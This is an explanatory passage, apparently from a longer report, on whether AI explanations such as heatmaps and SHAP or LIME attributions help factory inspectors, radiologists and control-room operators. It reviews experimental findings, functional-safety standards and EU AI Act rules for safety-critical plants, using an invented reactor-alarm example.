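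The timing of an explanation can change its effect. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons to support the AI's answer when their trust was low, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. The explanations were written arguments, not attributions. A SHAP list includes inputs that lowered the score, but it contains no argument that the score might be wrong. The method also depended on people rating their trust after every decision, which an operator cannot do during an alarm. Attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour were not accurate enough.

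Perhaps the most important factor is whether the explanation gives people something they can check. Players in the mushroom game could compare the mushroom with the examples, but students who read that age raised an income prediction could not find out what the person earned. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people consistently found the underlying evidence the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They opened it less often when they had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

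For a reactor alarm, the equivalent of that evidence is an independent measurement. An explanation that attributes the alarm to coolant flow could help if the display also shows the reading from a second flow meter or the temperature difference across the cooling jacket.

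## What happened when factory workers and control-room operators used explanations

Researchers have studied how explanations are used by factory workers, control-room operators, radiologists and people in simulations of industrial work. None of these studies was designed to test LIME or SHAP, and those that describe how the explanations were produced used other methods. They are still useful here, partly because some operators saw lists of important sensors that look much like a SHAP chart. The studies differ in how easily people could check what an explanation pointed to.

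### Circuit boards at Siemens

The most favourable result comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers each had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 printed circuit boards and approve or reject each board. The workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience and knew the products well. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing or wrong component.

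Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison and the model's quality score, from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Twenty-six workers were randomly assigned to also see a heatmap, an overlay that coloured the suspicious areas of the board. The other 22 saw the score without a heatmap.

| Result | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
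| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Defective boards approved, out of 28 | about 5 | about 2 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | about 8 | about 1 | 3 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The heatmaps raised it by 7.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 12 points. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board, so the improvement cost no time. (The invented reactor case borrowed its figures for operators without explanations from the first column.)

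Workers with only the scores did considerably worse than the model would have done alone, mainly because they overruled it when it was right. The reported averages imply that each of them approved four or five of the 26 boards that the model had correctly flagged as defective, while each worker with heatmaps approved about two. The heatmaps therefore led people to dismiss fewer true warnings, which is probably the study's most important result for safety. The heatmap group still let through about as many defective boards as the model would have alone, but it rejected fewer good ones.

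The evidence on wrong outputs is much more limited, because the model was wrong about only five boards, three of them good and two defective. Workers followed the model's wrong output in 15 of 110 decisions without heatmaps and 4 of 130 with them. The difference is statistically significant, but all these decisions concern the same five photographs, and another model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

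Senoner and colleagues excluded six workers who ran out of time, five of them from the group without heatmaps, and two others whose results were unusable or extremely poor. Including all eight gives a similar effect of 8.1 points. Defects were more common in the test than on the production line, which may have made workers more alert, though both groups saw the same boards.

### How Siemens's heatmaps differ from LIME and SHAP

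The software behind the heatmaps compared each photograph with 200 photographs of faultless boards, 50 for each type of product, using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are. The quality score was the overall similarity, rescaled to 100. The heatmap showed where the photograph differed most from the faultless ones.

A red patch in such a heatmap marks a part of the board that looks unusual, whereas LIME highlights the parts that the model's score depended on, which may not help a worker judge the board. In the husky experiment, for instance, looking more closely at the highlighted snow would not have helped anyone decide whether the animal was a wolf.

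Senoner and colleagues argue that the heatmaps contained no more information than the scores "from an AI perspective", since both groups received identical scores. But a worker can see from the heatmap which corner of the board to examine, and can't work that out from a score of 70. The experiment is good evidence that showing the location of a suspected defect helps experienced inspectors. It doesn't establish whether they would benefit as much from an attribution that explains a neural network's score, a question the paper's second experiment comes closer to answering.

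### Radiologists looking for lung lesions

In that experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. All the radiologists saw scores from a deep neural network, and 52 of them also saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients inside the network to find the image regions that mattered most for its output. Like LIME and SHAP, Grad-CAM provides post hoc explanations of an opaque model.

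| Result | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| X-rays without lesions flagged, out of 43 | about 14 | about 10 | 3 |

The heatmaps again improved overall accuracy, but this time the radiologists overruled fewer of the model's mistakes when they saw them. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help experts both follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. The radiologists' results support only the first part of that prediction. They look more like the results of Bansal and colleagues, whose participants accepted more of the AI system's recommendations, both correct and wrong, when they saw explanations.

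The drop from 57.7% to 50.8% could be due to chance, as the paper reports no significance test for it and the model was again wrong about only five images. The practical harm was limited. Both groups detected the same share of lesions, and the averages imply that most of the wrong outputs they followed were false alarms, which would lead to an unnecessary scan. Radiologists tend to be cautious because a missed lesion can be fatal. A control-room operator who worries about the cost of a shutdown may be more likely to follow a wrong all-clear than a false alarm.

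The researchers also applied DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation to the eight X-rays that the model had flagged. The heatmaps resembled those from Grad-CAM, with average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63 respectively. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the choice of method, but as with LIME and Kernel SHAP, agreement between methods does not show that any of them accurately reflects how the model works.

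### Highlights in the wrong place

The Siemens workers could benefit from the heatmaps only because the coloured areas usually contained the defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2024), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, examined what happens when the highlighted areas don't contain it. In two experiments that simulated quality control in a chocolate factory, participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars. They always knew whether the AI system had classified a mould as faulty, and in half of each experiment they also saw highlights on the image areas meant to justify the classification.

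The highlights made people faster. They reduced errors when the system correctly detected and highlighted a fault, but increased errors when they marked an intact area while the real fault was elsewhere. Eye-movement recordings showed that participants with highlights spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the fault less often, which may explain the increase in errors. The highlights affected some people much more than others.

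A misleading explanation can cause an inspector to miss a fault that the model detected. If the system correctly reports that a mould is faulty but highlights an intact bar, an inspector who examines that bar will find nothing wrong with it and may pass the mould, although a search of the whole mould would have revealed the fault.

The same could happen with the reactor alarm, where the LIME package can rank pressure above coolant flow. An operator who followed that ranking and found the pressure only slightly high might dismiss the alarm without checking the coolant flow.

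### Copper and pulp operators

Control-room operators usually work with columns of numbers rather than photographs. Two papers from the EXPLAIN Project describe how 14 Swedish-speaking operators responded to a forecasting model: *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) and *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Eight operators worked in copper mining, where the model made forecasts for flotation, which uses bubbles to separate copper minerals from crushed ore. The other six worked in paper pulp production, where the model forecast the Kappa number, which measures how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, remains after cooking.

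The model was a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that calculates a weight for each input as it makes a forecast. A dashboard showed these weights as a matrix of feature importance, alongside the forecast, the precision of earlier forecasts and the sensor readings. Although the weights come from inside the model rather than from LIME or SHAP, the display poses much the same problem for an operator, because it shows which sensors mattered and how much.

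For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room. Without first explaining the display, the researchers asked each operator to describe aloud what it showed. Later they covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operator to predict it from the explanations. Someone who understands why a model produces its forecasts should be able to do this reasonably well.

Most of the operators did not try to use the explanations. According to Brorsson and colleagues, only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators relied on them. These counts add up to 13 instead of 14 and do not match the paper's own group sizes, so the share is only roughly three in ten. The rest looked at their usual sensors and predicted where the process was heading, as they do every day.

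This also makes the test hard to interpret. If the model forecasts the process well, an experienced operator who also forecasts it well will match the model's output without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including as many wrong forecasts as right ones, because an operator would have to know something about how the model works to predict the wrong ones.

### Reading importance as cause

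Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important input was a cause of the forecast change, which fits how they normally think about cause and effect in the plant. This led to confusion in the pulp mill, where one of the important inputs to the Kappa number forecast was the Kappa number itself.

A recent Kappa reading is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next one because the pulping process changes slowly, although it makes no sense as a cause. If the last reading was 30, a forecast near 30 is sensible whatever caused it. However, an operator who wants a lower value cannot act on this information, because the Kappa number is what the operator is trying to change.

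In the flotation plant, the model's inputs included encoded calendar information, such as the day of the month, and operators could not see why. A calendar variable might help the forecast because it coincides with something that matters, perhaps a regular delivery or maintenance routine. An operator can't tell from its weight whether the model has found a useful pattern or a coincidence like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages.

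A more dangerous misunderstanding was that the model could act on its own, when it only made forecasts. Most participants thought it adjusted the important inputs to improve the results, and a few believed it could change the process directly, for example by adjusting the chemicals in the flotation plant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were drawing on their experience of other automation, since the plants already have functions that calculate the best dose of a liquid and apply it. An operator who thinks the model is already correcting a problem has no reason to step in, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such a belief could make operators passive.

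Some operators also misread the display of past precision, which showed how often earlier forecasts had fallen within certain ranges. They thought the ranges were limits within which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this, operators generally did not use the information to judge the forecast. This is a problem for any plan to make operators more careful by showing them a model's track record next to its explanation.

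### What the operators wanted instead

Operators wanted to explore the forecast the way they already troubleshoot the plant. They often plot several sensors in one chart and look for patterns that would explain a deviation. The dashboard could not show all the sensors at once, so they had to find a reading, remember it and scroll to the next one. In the flotation plant, all eight operators had trouble finding the information they needed. It took a series of follow-up questions to establish that the interface left out sensors they normally use.

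The importance matrix did lead operators to examine the high-ranking sensors first, a use that nobody had to explain to them. This suggests that a list of attributions can guide people through the plant's data even if they do not understand the numbers. The order of the list therefore matters a good deal, because the chocolate experiments found that people search less once a display has shown them where to look.

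Some participants said they would trust the model less if its forecasts turned out wrong, and some wanted an easy way to give feedback and see how it affected the model. Zhang and colleagues also propose that explanations focus on the sensors operators consider important, even where these don't match what the model uses. That would probably make the explanations more convincing, but it would also remove the main reason for having them. If a flotation forecast depended heavily on the day of the month and the display showed only familiar sensors, the operator would have no way to notice. A safer design would show the familiar sensors as ordinary plant data, separate from the explanation of what the model used.

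Neither paper compares operators with and without explanations or measures whether they made better decisions, so neither estimates the benefit or harm of explanations. The papers are useful for showing how people with years of plant experience read a chart of feature importance. A SHAP chart would be no more help to them in telling a cause from a correlation.

### A power plant's anomaly display

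Operators at a German coal-fired power plant were much more positive about a chart of sensor contributions. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* describes a dashboard that Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built for the plant at Boxberg, where a team of four or five monitors a 900-megawatt unit. Its model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce sensor readings from normal operation. It reproduces abnormal readings badly, so the size of its error serves as an anomaly score.

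A ring chart shows how much each sensor contributes to this error. The software does not need LIME or SHAP for this because the network already produces a separate error for each sensor. When an operator selects a sensor, the dashboard plots one line for its actual readings and another for approximately what they would have been in normal operation. It also marks similar past anomalies and lists the alarms that occurred at the same time.

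The researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each during a training day in September 2023. The operators' experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. All five found the dashboard very helpful. They rated the ring chart highest among the explanations because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to inspect the equipment. Most also gave top marks to the comparison of actual and expected readings, which takes a lot of work to make on their existing screens.

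The contrast with the copper and pulp operators may be partly because the numbers mean different things. A large share in the ring chart means that a sensor's readings differ from the network's estimates, and an operator can see the difference by comparing the two lines. A large weight in the forecasting model means only that the model used the sensor, whose readings may be entirely normal.

However, this enthusiasm is weak evidence of better decisions. Five people rated a demonstration that used old plant data. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants could tell real anomalies from false ones. Other experiments found that people can like an explanation that does not improve their judgement.

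The operators agreed that AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself. They were also wary of a button for objecting to an anomaly, because a colleague who always clicked "object" could train the model to treat real anomalies as false alarms and stop displaying them. A plant that retrains a model on operators' feedback would have to check that feedback against what inspectors found.

### Faster responses in a simulated control room

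Some systems recommend actions to the operator instead of showing which inputs mattered. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested such a system in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them taking a master's in chemical engineering. All had alarms and written procedures on screen, and 25 also received recommended actions, such as setting the nitrogen flow to a certain value. A probabilistic model of the plant generated the recommendations and a learning algorithm refined the exact settings, without LIME, SHAP or any other feature attribution.

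| Simulated failure | Average reaction time without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic control of tank pressure | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Temperature control in heat recovery | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The difference in the third row could be due to chance, but the first two are large. In both cases people reacted about three minutes sooner, which is a long time in an emergency like the one in Louisville.

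The abstract says that the system reduced cognitive workload, but the detailed results only partly support this. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly in overall score, mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was significantly lower with recommendations. Heart rates also tended to be lower, but this result was borderline.

The faster reactions may have come with a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next. Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted each scenario with questions about the situation, and the group with recommendations scored significantly lower. When participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, the groups did not differ significantly, so people with recommendations may have understood less without realising it. The researchers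 think that participants who worked through the procedures took longer but got to know the situation better.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report the opposite effect. They studied 47 participants using a similar system in a simulation of the same process, and concluded that decision support increased situational awareness and reduced perceived workload. The question remains unsettled, since the two papers disagree even though they come from the same research project and share six authors. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in which a support system for diagnosing abnormal conditions in nuclear plants cut both errors and decision times by 25% among 32 graduate students. That experiment doesn't help to resolve the disagreement because, according to Mietkiewicz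 and colleagues, it did not measure situation awareness.

Lower awareness does little harm as long as the recommendations are right. In the three formaldehyde scenarios, the system either reached the correct recommendation or told the operator to call for help, so the scenarios did not test whether less aware operators can catch advice that stays wrong. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using recommendations when time is short and written procedures otherwise. This seems sensible, though an operator who usually relies on the recommendations may be out of practice with the procedures when the system fails.

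### Why a defect is easier to check than a list of sensors

When a heatmap colours one corner of a circuit board, the worker can compare that corner with the same corner of the faultless board and see at a glance if a component is missing. The worker doesn't need to know how the software produced the heatmap or whether it is faithful to the model, because the photograph shows whether the component is there.

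If a SHAP chart gives coolant flow an attribution of 0.30, the operator has no photograph to check it against. The flow reading on the control screen doesn't help, because it is the same number the model received. It would look the same if the attribution should have been 0.60 or if the sensor had stuck.

If ease of checking explains the Siemens result, people without expertise should benefit too, since comparing two pictures takes little knowledge. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers, 288 of whom saw either scores alone or scores with heatmaps. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 87.6%, nearly as large an improvement as the factory workers had. This supports ease of checking as the explanation.

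The benefit should also shrink when there is no clear standard of comparison. Chest X-rays of healthy people vary widely, so the radiologists had no equivalent of the faultless board. Looking at a coloured area of a lung would not always show whether it contained a lesion. The radiologists did not catch more of the model's errors, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two experiments also differed in heatmap type, model accuracy and the participants' profession.

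The chocolate-factory results show that a quick look at the highlighted spot can confirm a fault there but cannot rule out a fault elsewhere. Similarly, an operator who checks the top three sensors on a list and finds them normal has learned very little about the rest of the plant.

Heatmaps may instead help mainly by saving people the effort of searching, as the faster decisions in the chocolate factory suggest. Researchers could test this by taking away the reference photograph. If the benefit comes from checking, heatmaps should help much less without the photograph. Senoner and colleagues gave everyone the photograph, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

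The Boxberg dashboard comes closest to a reference photograph for sensor data, because it draws the expected readings beside the actual ones. If the reactor's flow sensor stuck at a low value, the display would show a low line next to a normal one, and the gap would look like proof that the coolant had failed. Unlike an inspector at Siemens, who can see the board for herself, the operator would see only the faulty sensor's reading. The power-plant operators told Dix and colleagues that someone always has to go out and inspect the equipment, and one gave the example of an engine making a strange noise that nobody in the control room could hear.

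## Deciding what an explanation may be used for in a safety-critical plant

How much an explanation should be allowed to influence depends on how many protections remain when it is wrong. For example, someone who goes to inspect the equipment can catch a bad explanation before it does harm. Four uses, in order of increasing risk, leave very different amounts of protection. The last concerns a safety function, an action such as an automatic shutdown that brings a plant to a safe state or keeps it there.

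| Use | Time available | What must be true of the explanation | If it is wrong | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a model before deployment | Days or weeks | It names inputs the model really depends on | A flaw goes unnoticed, or developers chase one that isn't there | Tests on new data, a trial period and all the plant's own safeguards |
| Reviewing an incident | Weeks or months | It describes the model and data in use on the day | The plant fixes the wrong thing | Physical evidence, logs and witnesses |
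| Helping an operator prioritise alarms | Seconds or minutes | It is faithful, stable, quick to read and possible to check | The operator looks in the wrong place or dismisses a true alarm | The automatic shutdown and relief valves, if they are independent of the model |
| Justifying an action that affects a safety function | Often minutes | No property of the explanation is enough | The plant runs without its protection | Perhaps only a relief valve and the emergency services |

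### What each use demands

Before deployment, explanations work well for identifying possible problems with a model. The EXPLAIN Project has a fixed step in which process experts review what a newly trained model has learned and look for misleading patterns. If an explanation suggests that a fault classifier depends on which shift logged the data, a developer can check this in an afternoon by changing that input and rerunning the model. Sensible-looking explanations are much weaker evidence that a model is sound, because the engineer has read perhaps ten out of thousands, and those may not include the dangerous fault. Explanations at this stage can therefore justify rejecting a model but are not enough to approve one.

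Investigators reviewing an incident also have time, but they need the model that was running when it happened. If the plant retrains its classifier every month, an explanation computed in March may describe a different model from the one that ran in January. The plant therefore has to store the model version, the exact time window, the reference data, the random seed and the explanation that the operator saw. With these, investigators can examine the attributions and also rerun the model with a normal flow reading to see what score it would have given. The result explains the alarm, but they still have to examine the equipment to establish what happened in the reactor.

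The operator has much less time to do two jobs, which Kotriwala and colleagues separate as validating the model's output and choosing the right action. A feature attribution was designed for neither, though it can suggest an order in which to check the equipment. During the alarm flood at Milford Haven, however, an operator would have had 2.4 seconds for each explanation, so the plant must decide beforehand which alarms take priority when many sound together.

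A sensible limit is to use an explanation only to raise an alarm's priority or reorder the checks, never to lower the priority or silence the alarm. If the explanation is wrong, the operator then loses some time on an unnecessary check. However, if too many alarms become urgent, the operator cannot give any of them proper attention.

The fourth use includes bypassing an automatic shutdown, delaying it or raising the temperature at which it acts. Suppose the explanation attributes the reactor alarm to coolant flow, and the operator believes the flow sensor is stuck. The explanation contains no evidence about whether the sensor is stuck, so it does not justify bypassing the shutdown to keep the batch going.

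A decision to shut down early is different, because it usually leaves the plant in a safer state even if the explanation was wrong. Some shutdowns carry their own risks, which the plant's hazard analysis has to cover. In The National Law Review, legal commentators on American workplace safety recommend that people make the final call on stopping or restarting work. That is good advice for a restart, but an automatic shutdown should not wait for anyone to read an explanation, because it exists for cases where a person may be too late to stop the process.

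### How much an independent shutdown is worth

Invented numbers for the reactor show how these uses affect the risk. Suppose the reactor has one dangerous upset a year, and the shutdown fails on one in 100 demands (occasions when it has to act). An upset causes an accident if neither the operators nor the shutdown stops it.

| Situation | Demands on the shutdown | Average time between accidents |
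|---|---|---|
| Operators correct nine upsets in ten | One in ten years | 1,000 years |
| Misleading explanations reduce this to six in ten | Four in ten years | 250 years |
| Operators correct nine in ten, but bypass the shutdown on one demand in ten | One in ten years | About 92 years |

The second row shows the danger of using an explanation to help an operator prioritise alarms. The explanation plays no part in the shutdown itself, but accidents become four times as frequent because the shutdown has to act more often. The result in the third row is worse, even though the operators bypass the shutdown only about once a century.

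The calculation also assumes that the shutdown fails independently of the operators and the classifier. If the shutdown uses the same flow sensor as the classifier, and that sensor sticks at a normal value, the alarm and the shutdown can both miss a loss of coolant.

### Why explanations cannot supply a failure rate

IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, covers safety functions built from electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. It defines four safety integrity levels. A function that acts only occasionally must fail, on average, on fewer than one demand in ten to meet level 1 and fewer than one in 100 to meet level 2. The standard also requires a disciplined design process, since many failures come from mistakes that testing does not reveal.

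To demonstrate a failure rate below one in 100 with 95% confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need 299 demands in a row without a failure. For a rate below one in 1,000, the engineer would need 2,995. At one real demand a year, even the shorter test would take three centuries, so the engineer would need a simulator, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulation.

To estimate how often a model misses faults, an engineer has to count the misses, and explanations do not shorten that test. Reading hundreds of convincing explanations of past alarms reveals nothing about the faults the model missed, because a missed fault sounds no alarm and the operator never opens an explanation for it. An explanation can be computed afterwards for a missed fault, but it covers only that case.

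Explanations of single predictions are also a poor way to detect inputs outside the range of the training data. Suppose a random forest is trained on reactor temperatures up to 200°C, and the highest temperature at which any tree splits is 195°C. If the other readings stay the same, the forest gives the same score at 196°C and 300°C, and TreeSHAP gives the same attributions. These attributions are faithful to the model and add up correctly, but an operator cannot tell from them that a reactor at 300°C is 100°C hotter than anything in the training data. A simple check of each reading against its training range would detect this.

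### The functional-safety standards

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before LIME and SHAP existed, so it cannot mention them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists this second edition as the published one and gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. A catalogue entry for the European version of the draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), gave an earlier date, 7 September 2026. An engineer should therefore check the catalogue before citing either edition in a contract.

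The third edition clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, published for comment divides AI software into technology classes. Class I is software that engineers can develop and review with existing functional-safety methods. Class II needs additional methods, and the draft covers it only in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A small decision tree may well belong to class I, but a deep network trained on sensor histories is much harder to place there. Adding a SHAP chart does not move the network into class I, because the chart does not change the software that computes the alarm.

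This approach builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. Most plants would want the third arrangement, with a classifier advising the operator and an ordinary shutdown circuit that works independently of the classifier. Nemko, a certification company, points out that TR 5469 is a technical report, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements. A supplier's claim to "comply" with it does not show that a system meets any particular failure rate.

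TS 22440 will succeed the report and will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The examples were still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, an engineer who wants to use a neural network in a safety function has no settled international specification for the extra work that class II requires.

Process plants also have their own standard, IEC 61511, for safety instrumented systems. These are the sensors, logic and valves that carry out an emergency shutdown, and they are normally kept separate from everyday control. A plant with such a system can add an advisory classifier without making the shutdown depend on it, as long as the classifier shares no sensors or valves with that system and operators cannot use its output to justify a bypass.

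### What safety regulators advise

Regulators have so far mostly issued principles. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, distinguishes uses of AI by the consequences of a failure and by how much the system does without a person. By these criteria, a model that helps engineers search old maintenance records needs far less evidence than one that acts on a reactor. An explanation does not change the consequences of a failure, and it lowers the model's autonomy only if a person has the time and means to overrule the model.

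The 2025 guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies advises against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions. A fault classifier is a much narrower tool, but the guidance also warns about drift in process models, which applies directly to it. An explanation needs to be tested again if the model or the plant has changed since it was accepted.

According to a commentary in The National Law Review, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has issued no regulations specific to AI in safety programmes, and employers must still meet the ordinary ones. Camera systems that detect a hand near a press can supplement the required physical guards but cannot replace them.

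### What EU law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that can affect that accuracy and, where applicable, the features that help to explain the output.

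Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations, as a fault alarm does.

Neither article names SHAP, LIME or any other method. The EXPLAIN Project considers both directly relevant to industrial uses involving safety. A well-tested explanation could help a provider meet them, but installing SHAP is not enough by itself. Explanations work against Article 14 if they make operators follow more wrong outputs, as the persuasive ones did in the invented reactor case.

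Whether these articles apply depends on the system's purpose. Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include chemical reactors, paper mills or circuit-board factories.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, which could include an alarm classifier that operators have come to depend on.

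The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an infrastructure system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network can qualify. A tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline does not, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. An independent shutdown system that limits the harm from a bad explanation can therefore also take the model out of the high-risk category.

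The European Commission states that human involvement cannot change the purpose of a system, so a provider cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring an operator to approve each output. Showing the operator an explanation would not change the classification either.

The European Commission's reasoning is less convincing in its example of a system that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads to prevent it. The Commission treats this system as lacking a direct safety function, partly because a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. This reason covers only false alarms. If operators learn to rely on the warnings, they can be less prepared for an outage the system misses than they would have been without the system.

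These guidelines were a draft from May 2026, two months before the Omnibus changed the definition. They are also not binding. The European Commission's companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, with different dates for different systems:

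| System | Rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the infrastructure listed in Annex III | AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a product covered by Annex I, Section A, such as pressure equipment, where the product needs third-party assessment | AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in machinery | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | 2 August 2028 |
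| Fault or inspection model that is not a safety component | No high-risk duties | – |

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not apply directly to machinery, because the European Union moved it to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to Eurogip, a French occupational-risk body, that regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, but harmonised standards that address AI under it are not yet available.

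If a provider lawfully put a system into service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. A water company could therefore install a classifier in 2027 and still be using it in 2035 without Articles 13 and 14 applying, unless the company is a public authority, which must comply by August 2030. A company that regularly retrains its model would have to establish whether retraining counts as a significant change.

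The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not extend to this field. It covers certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, "with the exception of systems listed under point 2 thereof", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, and point 2 is critical infrastructure. Safety components in products are also excluded because they come under Annex I. Even where the right applies, it covers the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, which a list of feature attributions might not convey.

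The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, so the right has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system apply to Annex III only from December 2027. Someone injured at a power station cannot use the article on either date to demand an explanation of an alarm from a safety component.

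Article 4 still applies to the reactor alarm, whatever its classification. It requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of staff who work with their systems, although since the Omnibus it does not require them to guarantee any particular level. In a plant that uses attribution charts, an obvious first step is to address the operators' habit of reading an important input as a cause.

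### Models that need no separate explanation

An engineer can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argues for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that an explanation that matched a black-box model everywhere could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where.

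Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful columns and have been carefully prepared. She argues on theoretical grounds that if a dataset allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Having many such models helps an engineer who needs an interpretable one, though it also makes explanations unstable after retraining.

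The reactor alarm illustrates her point. Its formula, 0.10 + 0.10T + 0.10P + 0.60TF, fits on one line, and the last term shows that high temperature and low flow act together, whereas SHAP has to split that term between the two inputs. A process engineer could also see from the formula, before deployment, that low coolant flow adds nothing while the temperature is normal. No explanation of a high-temperature alarm would show this.

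One reply is that the raw data for many plant models does not come in meaningful columns. A camera image or an hour of vibration readings has to be turned into features first, and a readable rule is little help if people can't interpret the features it uses. Researchers, including Rudin's own group, have built models that classify images by comparing them with typical examples, but these are harder to develop than a decision tree.

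Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), questions whether simple types of model stay readable as they grow. A linear model with thousands of terms or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. People may also misread a clear model, as the experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed.

These replies narrow Rudin's argument but do not refute it. For a fault classifier that uses a few dozen well-understood sensor readings, the engineer should at least train a readable model and compare how many faults it and the black box miss. If there is no difference, choosing the black box means having to validate an extra explanation for no benefit. A readable model still needs the same evidence about failure rates and the same independent shutdown.

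### Counterfactuals, uncertainty and physical checks

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Returning either the temperature or the coolant flow to normal would stop the reactor alarm, but returning the pressure to normal would not. Such an explanation is easier to act on than an attribution of 0.30, and an engineer can verify it with one run of the model.

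A counterfactual explanation can be dangerous if the operator takes it as an instruction. In the Tennessee Eastman fault in which the cooling water is warm, restoring the water's usual flow might well silence the alarm while the reactor overheats. A counterfactual display for operators should therefore include only changes that process engineers have approved as safe.

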